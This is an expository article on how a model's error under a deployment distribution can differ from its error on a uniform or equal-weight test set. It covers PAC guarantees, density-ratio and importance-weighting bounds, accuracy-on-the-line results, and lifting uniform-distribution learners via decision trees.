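# Evaluating learned models under structured deployment distributions rather than uniform test sets

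## What does a test score say, and about which inputs?

A learned model is a rule that a computer program works out from examples and that labels inputs, for instance by marking whether an e-mail is fraudulent or a scan shows a tumour. People test the model by running it on inputs whose correct labels they know and counting its mistakes, so the score depends on which inputs they chose as well as on the model. If a model fails on one kind of input, the same model will score well where that kind is rare and badly where it is common. The inputs a model receives in use are usually concentrated on a few kinds, and their features tend to be correlated, but many of the strongest theorems about learning assume that inputs are spread evenly over every possibility. How much results for evenly spread inputs imply about the inputs in use is a question for both learning theory and the practice of testing.

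Suppose a mail filter receives three yes/no facts about each message: whether it contains a link, whether the sender is unknown, and whether it has an attachment. This gives eight possible inputs. A message is fraudulent exactly when it has a link and an unknown sender, but the filter flags only the fraudulent messages that have no attachment. It is therefore wrong on one of the eight inputs, the one where all three answers are yes. The frequencies below are invented.

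| Link, unknown sender, attachment (1 = yes) | Correct label | Filter's label | Uniform | Mail last year | Mail this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fine | fine | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 0, 1 | fine | fine | 12.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 0, 1, 0 | fine | fine | 12.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 0, 1, 1 | fine | fine | 12.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 1, 0, 0 | fine | fine | 12.5% | 3% | 3% |
| 1, 0, 1 | fine | fine | 12.5% | 1% | 1% |
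| 1, 1, 0 | fraud | fraud | 12.5% | 32% | 2% |
| 1, 1, 1 | fraud | **fine** | 12.5% | 0% | 30% |

The error of a model h under a distribution D is the probability that h(x) differs from the correct label f(x) when x is drawn at random from D. The filter's error is 12.5% under the uniform distribution, zero under last year's mail and 30% under this year's. Each figure is correct for its own distribution, but the filter's owner cares about the error under the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. The deployment distribution today is this year's mail, so the error that matters to the owner is 30%.

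Between the two years, the fraudsters began attaching files to their messages. This changed how often each possible message occurred but not its correct label, which is the definition of covariate shift. Under covariate shift, a fixed model still makes mistakes on the same inputs, and only the weight of each mistake changes. If the owner had instead decided to count any attachment from a stranger as fraud, the labels would have changed, and knowing the new frequencies would not be enough to correct the old score.

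In the simplest case, a test set consists of independent draws from some distribution, and the share the model gets wrong estimates its error under that distribution. With a thousand uniform draws, the estimate of the filter's error would be 12.5%, give or take about one percentage point. A million draws would narrow the margin to a few hundredths of a point but would not bring the estimate closer to 30%.

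### Two meanings of "uniform"

In theoretical work, the uniform distribution gives every possible input the same probability, which is 1/2^n when there are n binary features. In benchmarking, people loosely call a test uniform when every item counts equally towards the score. "Equal-weight test set" is a better name, because equal weighting has little to do with the uniform distribution. If someone writes 100 messages by hand and five are of the kind the filter misses, the filter scores 95%. On 100 messages copied from this week's inbox, it scores about 70%. Both lists weight their items equally, so the difference comes from how the messages were chosen. Equal weighting does no harm in the inbox list, because the common kinds of message appear there many times.

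A benchmark also could not easily be uniform in the theorist's sense, where every possible input is equally likely. A hundred binary features allow about 10^30 inputs, and a uniform draw sets each feature by a fair coin flip. For text, a uniform draw would produce a string of random characters. A theorem about uniform inputs therefore does not apply to a benchmark just because the benchmark weights its items equally.

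### A fixed model and a learning algorithm

The claim "this performs well" is also ambiguous because "this" can mean a fitted model or the algorithm that produced it. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes the risks of the two. A model's risk is its expected loss on a new data point, with the model held fixed. An algorithm's risk is the average of that expected loss over all the training sets the algorithm might have received. If a researcher tests one fitted logistic regression on held-out data and concludes that logistic regression works well on the problem, the test measured the model's risk, but the conclusion is about the algorithm's risk.

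Confusing the fitted model's risk with the algorithm's risk matters because the algorithm's risk is harder to estimate. The fitted model's risk is easy to estimate from held-out data. But Luo and Barber prove that any test of the algorithm's risk that can only run the algorithm, not analyse it, is fundamentally limited in what it can establish unless the available data are many times larger than the training set in question.

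Learning theory avoids the limit by analysing the algorithm. Its standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the modern definition, which fixes a class of possible target functions, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. An algorithm learns the class if, for every target f in it and every distribution D, the algorithm takes a bounded number of labelled examples from D and, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of those examples, outputs a model whose error under the same D is at most ε.

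The mail filter's rule is what one such algorithm would produce. The elimination algorithm learns conjunctions, that is, ANDs of features or their negations:

1. Start with the AND of every feature and every negation (six conditions here), which no message can satisfy.
2. For each fraudulent example, strike out every condition that the example violates.
3. Output what remains.

For a finite set of H candidate rules, (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough. Three features allow 27 conjunctions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 63 messages are therefore enough, whatever the distribution.

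In last year's mail, every fraudulent example is of the form (1, 1, 0), so the algorithm keeps the conditions "link", "unknown sender" and "no attachment", which make up the filter in the table. This filter has zero error on last year's mail, which satisfies the theorem, but 30% error on this year's. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers this year's mail only if the algorithm is run again on it. Among 63 new messages, at least one of the form (1, 1, 1) is almost certain to appear. The algorithm then drops "no attachment", and the error falls to at most 2%.

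A PAC theorem's guarantee applies to a training procedure, so it does not by itself certify a model that someone has already trained. The guarantee also requires that the training data come from the distribution where the model will work and that the target belong to the concept class. Servedio illustrates the restriction on the distribution with an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. A held-out test evaluates the trained model itself. A correctly labeled sample of this year's mail would reveal the filter's 30% error regardless of how the filter was made, but it would give no assurance about the next filter from the same algorithm.

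### Why theorists assume uniform inputs

The PAC definition above is distribution-free, meaning the algorithm must succeed for every D. This is demanding because a complicated D can make even a simple target hard to learn. Theorists therefore also study distribution-specific learning, in which D is known and well behaved. For binary features, they usually choose the uniform distribution.

Uniformity buys independence between features, and independence makes Fourier analysis work. Write −1 for yes and +1 for no. Any function of n such features is a sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the features and its degree is the size of the subset. With x₁ for the link, x₂ for the unknown sender and −1 for fraud, the correct rule in the mail example is

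f = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

Under the uniform distribution, the product of two different parities is +1 and −1 equally often, so it averages to zero. A learner can find the coefficient of x₁ by averaging the label times x₁ over its examples. Every other term cancels, leaving ½. This cancellation is called *orthogonality*, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that uniform inputs make it exact.

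In this year's mail, the link and unknown-sender features agree in 92% of messages, so x₁x₂ averages 0.84, up from zero. When the learner takes the same average over this mail, the terms no longer cancel, and its estimate for the coefficient of x₁ is 0.92. The learner might still produce a usable filter, but the earlier proof no longer guarantees one.

When the cancellation holds, it makes possible a general learning method, the low-degree algorithm, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan introduced in 1989. The algorithm estimates the coefficient of every parity of degree at most d, adds up the terms, and uses the sign of the sum as the label. Under uniform inputs, the squared coefficients of a ±1-valued function add up to 1. If the coefficients above degree d contribute less than ε to that total for every function in a class, the algorithm learns the class to error of order ε in time n^O(d). But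 for a parity of k features, whose only nonzero coefficient is at degree k, the method is little better than trying every set of k features. And under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are small circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn, even from uniform inputs.

### The case of DNF formulas

Dropping the uniform assumption makes learning harder, most clearly for DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs. "Link and unknown sender, or attachment and no subject line and sent at night" is a DNF formula with two terms. Valiant posed the problem of learning them in 1984, and it has remained a central problem in learning theory.

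On uniform inputs, a term with t conditions holds with probability 2^−t, so one with 20 conditions holds for about one input in a million. Deleting every term with 20 or more conditions from a 1,000-term formula therefore changes the output on fewer than one input in a thousand. The learner can ignore long terms and search among the short ones, of which there are far fewer. Verbeurgt's 1990 algorithm uses this approach and, for formulas of polynomial size, runs in time n^O(log(n/ε)). This is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

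The shortcut fails under an arbitrary D. Suppose fraudsters send millions of messages from one template that fixes 50 features. A term that requires all 50 values would hold for a uniform input with probability 2^−50, but it may hold for a third of the mail that arrives, and deleting it could cause errors on all of those messages.

Klivans and Servedio (2004) give the best distribution-free algorithm for formulas of polynomial size in *Learning DNF in Time 2^{O(n^{1/3})}*. They showed that the output of any DNF formula with s terms over n features is the sign of some polynomial of degree about n^(1/3) log s, which a learner can fit by linear programming. The running time is exp(Õ(n^(1/3))), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For a formula with as many terms as features, and ignoring constants, the exponent is larger than in the uniform case by a factor of n^(1/3), or 10 for 1,000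 features.

Nobody knows whether the gap for DNF is inherent to the problem or only reflects the algorithms found so far. The degree bound matches, up to a logarithmic factor, a lower bound that Minsky and Papert proved in 1968, so a much faster algorithm would need a different idea. Servedio surveys hardness results that rule out polynomial time in the distribution-free setting, given plausible assumptions about random logic formulas, but as stated they do not rule out quasipolynomial time. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) gives a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for any distribution D, but only for formulas whose terms all have the same length, and only when the learner can also ask for the correct label of any input it chooses.

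Monotone functions are another class that is easier to learn under uniform inputs. Their output never switches from 1 to 0 when a feature switches from 0 to 1. Kearns, Li and Valiant gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns any such function slightly better than coin-flipping under uniform inputs. Without the uniform assumption, any algorithm needs exponential time to do as well, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption.

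### Between uniform and arbitrary

The mildest departure from uniform inputs is a product distribution, in which the features stay independent but each has its own frequency. Many results for the uniform distribution have analogues for product distributions. But the features of deployment inputs are rarely independent. In this year's mail, 36% of messages have a link, 36% have an unknown sender and 43% have an attachment. A product distribution with those frequencies gives the combination of all three, which the filter gets wrong, a probability of 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.43, or 5.6%. A tester who matched each feature's frequency but ignored the correlations would take that as the filter's error rate, which is further from the true 30% than the uniform test's estimate.

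A subcube is the set of all inputs that share fixed values on some features, and its codimension is the number of fixed features. Messages with a link and an unknown sender form a subcube of codimension 2. They make up 32% of this year's mail, and the filter is wrong on 30 of those 32 percentage points. Theorists measure how far apart two distributions are overall with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. The distance between this year's mail and the uniform distribution is 0.55, because the largest difference is on the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which together make up 80% of the mail and 25% of the uniform distribution.

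Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition*, acknowledge that uniform-distribution learning is a stylised model, since real data are correlated. They study structured distributions, which fall between uniform and arbitrary distributions. These are not uniform but have a short description, for instance a modest number of subcubes with uniform inputs inside each. They convert a learner for uniform inputs into a learner for such distributions, which is called lifting. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, do this under weaker requirements. Both papers' guarantees apply to a learner that trains on examples from the structured distribution D, not to a model already trained on uniform inputs.

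## How far can the error in deployment exceed the error on a uniform test set?

The mail filter was wrong on 12.5% of uniform inputs and on 30% of this year's mail. Another filter with the same uniform error could have done much better or much worse on that mail, depending on which inputs it got wrong. A tester who knows the uniform error and has some measure of how far the deployment distribution is from uniform can still calculate an upper bound on the deployment error.

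Let B be the set of inputs that a fixed model gets wrong. Covariate shift does not change B. The uniform error e is the probability of B under the uniform distribution U, and the deployment error D(B) is its probability under the deployment distribution D.

### Three bounds

No set of inputs can differ in probability between D and U by more than their total variation distance. This holds for B too, so

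D(B) ≤ e + TV(D, U).

The two sides are equal when the model is wrong on exactly those inputs that are more frequent in deployment than under the uniform distribution. For the filter, the bound is 12.5% plus 55 points, or 67.5%. The two sides would be equal for a different filter that failed only on (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), since its error would be 25% under the uniform distribution and 80% on this year's mail.

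The density ratio w(x) = D(x)/U(x) gives a bound that depends on e by multiplication. The deployment error is the sum of w(x)U(x) over the inputs in B. Replacing every ratio in that sum by the largest one, w_max, can only increase it, so

D(B) ≤ e × w_max.

The bound is exact when every mistake falls on an input with the largest ratio. In this year's mail, the largest ratio is 4, for the message (0, 0, 0), so the bound is 4 × 12.5% = 50%. The filter's one mistake is on a message with a ratio of 2.4, so its error in deployment is 2.4 × 12.5% = 30%, as shown in the table.

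A single freak input can make w_max enormous. Averaging the squared ratio over uniform inputs softens this. Call that average M. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to w and to a function that is 1 on the mistakes and 0 elsewhere, gives

D(B) ≤ √(e × M).

For this year's mail, M is about 2.82 and the bound is 59%. Equality holds only if deployment consists entirely of inputs the model gets wrong, all equally likely, which makes the error 100%. So for a model that makes any mistakes, a bound below 100% is always higher than the actual deployment error, though often not by much. Subtracting the averages before applying the same inequality gives a slightly sharper bound, e + √(e(1 − e)(M − 1)), which is exact whenever w takes one value on the mistakes and a single lower value everywhere else.

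### One example through all three

Suppose a model has a uniform error of 1%, and its deployment inputs are uniform on a subcube of codimension 5. The subcube contains one input in 32, so the density ratio is 32 inside it and zero outside. The mean squared ratio is also 32, because the squared ratio is 32² on one input in 32 and zero on the rest. The table shows the same calculation for other codimensions, with e = 1%.

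| Codimension | Ratio inside | Total variation bound | Ratio bound | Squared-ratio bound | Items inside, of 10,000 uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 2% | 14% | 5,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 88.5% | 8% | 28% | 1,250 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.9% | 32% | 57% | about 312 |
| 6 | 64 | 99.4% | 64% | 80% | about 156 |
| 7 | 128 | none | none | none | about 78 |

At codimension 5, the total variation bound is close to useless, since it excludes only error rates above 97.9%. The ratio bound of 32% is the true worst case. The model reaches it if all its mistakes, which make up 1% of the cube, lie inside the subcube, which makes up 3.125%. At codimension 7, the subcube is smaller than the set of mistakes, so the model could be wrong on every input it receives. To get a better bound there, the tester would need to know something about where the mistakes are.

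The ratio bound is the tightest throughout the table because a distribution that is uniform on one set has w_max equal to M. The order changes when a small part of deployment is very concentrated. Suppose 90% of deployment inputs are uniform on a subcube of codimension 2, and the other 10% are uniform on a separate subcube of codimension 10. The ratio is 3.6 on the first subcube and 102.4 on the second. With e = 1%, the ratio bound exceeds 100%, the total variation bound is 76% and the squared-ratio bound is 37%.

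The exact worst case is about 13%, which none of these figures equals. Anyone who knows D completely can find it by ranking the inputs by density ratio and assuming that the model fails on the top 1%. The bounds are for people who know only a summary of D.

### Reweighting the test items

If the density ratio w(x) is known for each test item, the tester can estimate the deployment error instead of bounding it. Importance weighting multiplies each item's loss (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) by w(x) and averages the results. The expected value of this average is exactly the deployment error. In the mail example, one uniform draw in eight is the message the filter misses, and that message has weight 2.4, so the weighted average is 30%. The same million uniform draws can therefore be used to estimate the error on this year's mail, although their unweighted average is 12.5%.

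The method requires a test distribution that gives some probability to every input that occurs in deployment. A uniform distribution always meets this requirement. Last year's mail contained no message of the form (1, 1, 1), so it fails the requirement, and reweighting it cannot account for errors on those messages.

The cost is variance. Take the model at codimension 5 in its worst case, with a deployment error of 32%. About 312 of 10,000 uniform test items fall in the subcube, and the rest have weight zero. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, against 0.5 points for 10,000 items drawn from deployment itself. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 10,000 brings it down to 2.6 points. (A tester who knew the subcube beforehand would do better to draw the items inside it, which is where stratified testing starts.)

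Statisticians summarise the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For N uniform items this is close to N/M, with the same M as in the squared-ratio bound. With 10,000 uniform items, the effective sample size is 312 at codimension 5 and about 3,550 for this year's mail.

The effective sample size can mislead when the weights are very uneven. If a sample happens to miss the rare, heavily weighted inputs, its weights will look fairly even and the formula will give too high a value. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, make the same criticism of variances estimated from the weighted sample. They also show that even the true variance is a poor guide to how large a sample importance sampling needs.

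Their own answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a uniform test set is

L = Σ D(x) ln w(x).

This is the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs, measured in nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a sample of roughly exp(L) is both necessary and sufficient, provided that ln w(x) stays close to its average for most deployment inputs. With N = exp(L + t) items, the weighted estimate misses the true error by at most

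√D(B) × (exp(−t/4) + 2√p)

on average, where p is the probability that a deployment input has ln w above L + t/2. For the converse they take the simplest quantity there is, the constant 1. The weights ought to average 1. With only exp(L − t) items they probably average well below that, since the sample has missed the inputs that make up most of deployment.

On the subcube of codimension 5, L is ln 32, so exp(L) is 32, the same as M. The two measures can differ greatly when there are many features. Suppose deployment has 100 independent features, each equal to +1 with probability 0.7 instead of the uniform distribution's 0.5. Each feature adds 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or 0.082 nats, to L. The total is 8.2 nats, so the threshold exp(L) is about 3,700 test items. M is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, so a tester who chose the number of items from the variance would ask for hundreds of times more.

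The figure of 3,700 is rough. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats here, and one standard deviation either way moves the threshold to about 80 or about 180,000. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorems are more precise than the single threshold in their abstract. The threshold clearly grows with the number of features, reaching about 14 million with 200 such features, and correlations between features can produce even larger ratios.

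Shifting the probability that each of 100 features is +1 from 50% to 70% can raise a model's error from about 1% to about 97%. This happens when the model is wrong exactly on the inputs where 62 or more features are +1.

When the deployment error is small, an estimate that is off by one percentage point may be useless, and the tester wants the right order of magnitude. For this, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace D in the divergence with D restricted to the mistakes. Suppose the model at codimension 5 has a deployment error of 1%. Its mistakes inside the subcube then make up one in 3,200 uniform inputs, and the threshold is 3,200 items. A uniform test of 10,000 items would contain about three of these mistakes.

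Total variation distance is a weak guide to sample size for the same reason that it gave a weak bound. It never exceeds 1, so it barely distinguishes a subcube of codimension 7 from one of codimension 70. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives necessary sample sizes from several measures of distance and finds that the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence (which equals M − 1) give sharper requirements than total variation.

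### Accuracy on the line

All three bounds allow for the worst possible placement of the mistakes. Measured results have often followed a much more regular pattern. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution, then plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit scales, which stretch the regions near 0% and 100%. The points fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the different distribution that the line accounts for.

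| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a fresh collection made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | ImageNet-V2, likewise | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
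| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models lost accuracy on the new data by an amount that their accuracy on the old data predicted, so the line relating the two accuracies was not the diagonal. Miller and colleagues point out that classical bounds can't describe this pattern, because they make the new accuracy predictable only where it nearly equals the old one. To use such a line, a team needs several models and some data from the new distribution, since the old accuracies alone don't determine its slope or position. The old data in these experiments always came from the training distribution, not from the uniform distribution over all possible inputs.

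Miller and colleagues offer a simple model to explain why the accuracies fall near a line. It has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud. The shift scales the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and adds a step in a random direction. For any linear classifier, the probit of the new accuracy is then close to α/γ times the probit of the old one, and the discrepancy shrinks like one over the square root of the dimension. With α/γ = 0.7, as in their simulation, an accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, and 99% becomes 94.8%.

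The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier, whereas the bounds allow shifts toward inputs the classifier gets wrong. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the linear relation can fail in the Gaussian model too. The question for any particular deployment is therefore whether the change in inputs is related to where the model is weak.

Miller and colleagues found cases where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data did not follow a linear relationship. Models with 95% accuracy on breast-cancer tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. When the shift was Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, which is consistent with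 their theoretical model.

### Benchmarks that contain no harmful shift

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes in the images. Doctors insert these tubes after the diagnosis, so such a model can score well on images from treated patients but miss collapsed lungs in the untreated patients it is meant to diagnose.

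A model of this kind should break the line, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, and a growing number of papers since 2021 have examined why such models so rarely seemed to. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features are enough to make the correlation negative, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attributed the problem to the benchmarks. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line, which by their argument means that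 those datasets cannot expose this reliance, even though people use them to test for it.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets for comparing methods designed for unfamiliar distributions. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, matched the best of these methods across all the datasets. This result is weak evidence against the special methods if the suite mostly lacks shifts that make shortcuts fail, because a method that avoids shortcuts would then have had little chance to outperform ordinary training.

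The satellite and wildlife data record real changes, but they may not show that harmful shifts are uncommon, because accuracy averaged over a test set can hide such shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for a subset on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on the new data. The method found such subsets across widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test items. In a medical example from MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

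Searching for reversals will turn up some by chance, so how much they matter depends largely on whether the subsets are coherent, recognisable kinds of input. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that they are, and the X-ray patients are a plausible example.

The possible increase in error also depends on the size of the subsets. If deployment moved entirely onto half of the test set, no item's density ratio relative to that test set would exceed 2, so by the ratio bound no model's error could more than double. The ranking of two models could still flip. Suppose model A has 18% error on the first half and 2% on the second, for 10% overall, while model B has 6% and 18%, for 12% overall. If a team chose A for its lower overall error and deployment then moved to the first half, A's error would be three times B's.

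### A guarantee for uniform inputs, used elsewhere

The ratio bound also applies to a model whose uniform error comes from a theorem, as in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026). The paper's algorithm learns a rule over n binary features in rounds. Each round picks the few features that most influence the remaining errors, fits a small logical formula to them and uses it to correct the current rule. The algorithm then converts the final rule into an equivalent neural network. The network's uniform error is its truth-table error, the share of all 2^n inputs that it gets wrong.

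The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that runs for up to r rounds, with fresh data in each. If the remaining errors never depend on more than S features, and the influential features stand out clearly enough for the algorithm to find them, then T uniform examples reduce the truth-table error to order √(r(2^S + S log n)/T), ignoring smaller terms.

In an appendix, Ghoukasian and Kratsios extend this guarantee to any input distribution, with the same formula. Like any PAC guarantee, it applies to algorithms trained on examples from D. For a network trained on uniform examples, only the ratio bound applies, so a truth-table guarantee of ε becomes 32ε on a subcube of codimension 5. Restoring the guarantee to ε without deployment data would require reducing the uniform error by a factor of 32. Because the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, that takes 1,024 times as many uniform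 examples.

The density ratio also bounds how much a feature's influence can change in deployment. A feature's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the output. Its influence under D lies between its uniform influence times the smallest density ratio and its uniform influence times the largest. For the subcube of codimension 5, those ratios are 0 and 32, so a feature with a uniform influence of 1% could have any influence from 0 to 32% in deployment. The algorithm may therefore need to select different features in deployment.

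Retraining on D can also violate an assumption in the proof that the algorithm can estimate influences. The proof assumes that each input comes with a copy in which one feature is flipped. If deployment fixes that feature, the flipped copy never appears in D.

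## How can a guarantee proved for uniform inputs be carried to a distribution made of uniform pieces?

A model with 1% error on uniform inputs can have as much as 32% error on a subcube of codimension 5. A team that can retrain may be able to do better, because inputs inside the subcube are uniform, so an algorithm that provably learns from uniform inputs will also learn from examples drawn there. If deployment consists of several such subcubes, the team can train a separate model on each and send every new input to the model for its subcube. But the team doesn't know where the subcubes are. In 2023, Blanc and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds them and analyzed the resources the whole procedure needs.

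### Decision-tree complexity

A decision tree tests one yes/no feature at a time, and each result determines the next test until the input reaches a leaf. The inputs that reach a given leaf agree on every feature tested along the way, so they form a subcube. A tree's depth is the largest number of features it tests on any input. The decision-tree complexity of a distribution is the smallest depth d of a tree in which all inputs at the same leaf have the same probability. The uniform distribution has complexity 0. Every distribution over n features has complexity at most n, because a tree that tests all of them ends with one input per leaf.

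Take three features with values −1 and +1, and the following invented distribution.

| Leaf | Share of deployment | Inputs in the leaf | Probability of each | Density ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 50% | 4 | 12.5% | 1 |
| x₁ = +1, x₂ = −1 | 40% | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| x₁ = +1, x₂ = +1 | 10% | 2 | 5% | 0.4 |

Its depth is 2. Adding 97 more features, each set by a fair coin, would put more inputs in every leaf without changing the depth or the density ratios. Low depth still allows much variety, since a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves and test 1,023 different features, ten on any path. But all inputs in a leaf must have exactly equal probabilities, so this year's mail in the fraud example has depth 3, the maximum for three features.

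### The influence of a feature on a distribution

To find the tree, an algorithm needs to know which features matter. Blanc and colleagues measure this with the density ratio w(x), which is 2^n times the probability of x. Draw x uniformly, re-draw its feature i with a fair coin to get x′, and average the change:

Inf_i(D) = average of |w(x) − w(x′)|.

This is the influence of feature i on the distribution D. It concerns how common inputs are, whereas a feature's influence on a model concerns the model's output.

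In the example, switching x₁ changes the ratio by 0.6 whatever the other features are. The coin leaves x₁ unchanged half the time, so x₁ has influence 0.3. Switching x₂ changes the ratio by 0 when x₁ = −1 and by 1.2 when x₁ = +1. The average change is 0.6, and the coin leaves x₂ unchanged half the time, so x₂ also has influence 0.3. The influence of x₃ is 0, so the total influence is 0.6.

The algorithm relies on two facts about influence. The first is that splitting on a feature removes exactly that feature's influence. If we divide the inputs by feature i and average the total influence of the distribution inside each half, weighting each half by its share of deployment, we get the old total minus Inf_i(D). Feature i no longer varies within either half, so it contributes nothing. The other features' influences are averages over inputs, so computing them in two parts doesn't change them.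 After a split on x₁, the half with x₁ = −1 is uniform and has total influence 0. The other half puts 80% of its inputs on x₂ = −1, which gives it a total of 0.6. The average is 0.3, which equals the original total of 0.6 minus x₁'s influence of 0.3.

The other fact is that total influence limits the distance from uniform:

2 × TV(D, U) ≤ Inf(D).

The inequality follows from changing one uniform input x into an independent uniform input y, one feature at a time. The expected change in w at each step is the influence of that feature, so w(x) and w(y) differ on average by at most the total influence. The left-hand side is the average gap between w(x) and its mean of 1, which is no larger than the average gap between w(x) and w(y). In the example, the total variation distance is 0.15, so the left-hand side is 0.30, which is below 0.6.

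A leaf with almost no total influence is almost uniform. Measuring the distance from uniform directly would take about 2^n/n samples, and Blanc and colleagues know of no way to improve on this with the extra access their algorithm uses. That access does, however, let the algorithm estimate influence efficiently. For a distribution of depth d, total influence overstates the distance by at most a factor of order d, so it is a usable substitute.

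### Searching for the tree

The obvious greedy algorithm splits on the most influential feature, then does the same in each half. It works, but its guarantee requires a tree of depth O(d²), even though depth d would be enough. Ignoring constants, for d = 5 the tree could have up to 2^25 (about 33.5 million) leaves instead of 32, and each leaf needs its own training examples.

A small example shows how the greedy choice can make a tree deeper than necessary. Suppose there are four features, and each input has density ratio 1.5 or 0.5. When x₁ and x₂ are both +1, the sign of x₃ determines the ratio; otherwise the sign of x₄ does. Three questions are enough if the tree asks about x₁, then x₂, then whichever feature determines the ratio. But x₄ determines it in three quarters of cases and has influence 0.375, against 0.125 for each of the others, so the greedy algorithm asks about x₄ first. Among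 inputs with x₄ = −1, only those with x₁, x₂ and x₃ all equal to +1 have ratio 1.5, and checking that can take three more questions, which gives the greedy tree depth 4.

Blanc and colleagues search instead. For a permitted total variation error ε, their algorithm works as follows, starting from the whole input space:

1. Estimate every feature's influence inside the current subcube, multiplied by the subcube's average density ratio so that rare regions count for less. The candidates are the features that reach τ = ε/(8d²).
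2. If there are no candidates, or the path already has d questions, stop and make this subcube a leaf.
3. Otherwise, try each candidate as the next question, and build the best subtree for each answer in the same way with one question fewer.
4. Keep the candidate whose finished tree has the lowest average total influence in its leaves.

In the four-feature case with d = 3, the search tries x₁ as well as x₄ and keeps a tree with no influence left in its leaves. The general proof starts from the true tree of depth d and prunes the questions with influence below τ. Pruning adds little error and leaves a tree of depth at most d in which every question has influence at least τ. The search considers this pruned tree, so the tree it returns has no more influence left in its leaves than the pruned tree does.

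In their overview, Blanc and colleagues describe the candidates as the O(d) most influential features, but the algorithm they analyse selects them with the threshold. By their count, at most 8d³/ε features pass it at each node. For d = 3 and ε = 0.1 that is 2,160, so with 100 features the threshold may exclude very few. It is more useful when the number of features, n, is large, because the limit is still 2,160 with a million features. The search makes at most (8d³/ε)^d recursive calls and runs in time n × (d/ε)^O(d), not counting the time to compute influences.

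### Training in the leaves

Once it has the tree, the lifting algorithm draws labelled examples from the deployment distribution and sorts them into leaves. In each leaf, it replaces every feature the tree has fixed with a fair coin flip, so that the examples look uniform over all n features, and then runs the base learner on them. The final model sends a new input down the tree and returns the answer of the model trained in the leaf the input reaches.

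The error of the combined model is the average of the leaf models' errors, weighted by each leaf's share of deployment examples. With the three leaves in the table, it is 0.5e₁ + 0.4e₂ + 0.1e₃. If the base learner needs 1,000 examples, the rarest leaf gets them only after about 10,000 deployment examples. The proof ignores any leaf that receives less than ε/2^d of deployment examples, because there are at most 2^d leaves, so the ignored ones together add at most ε to the error.

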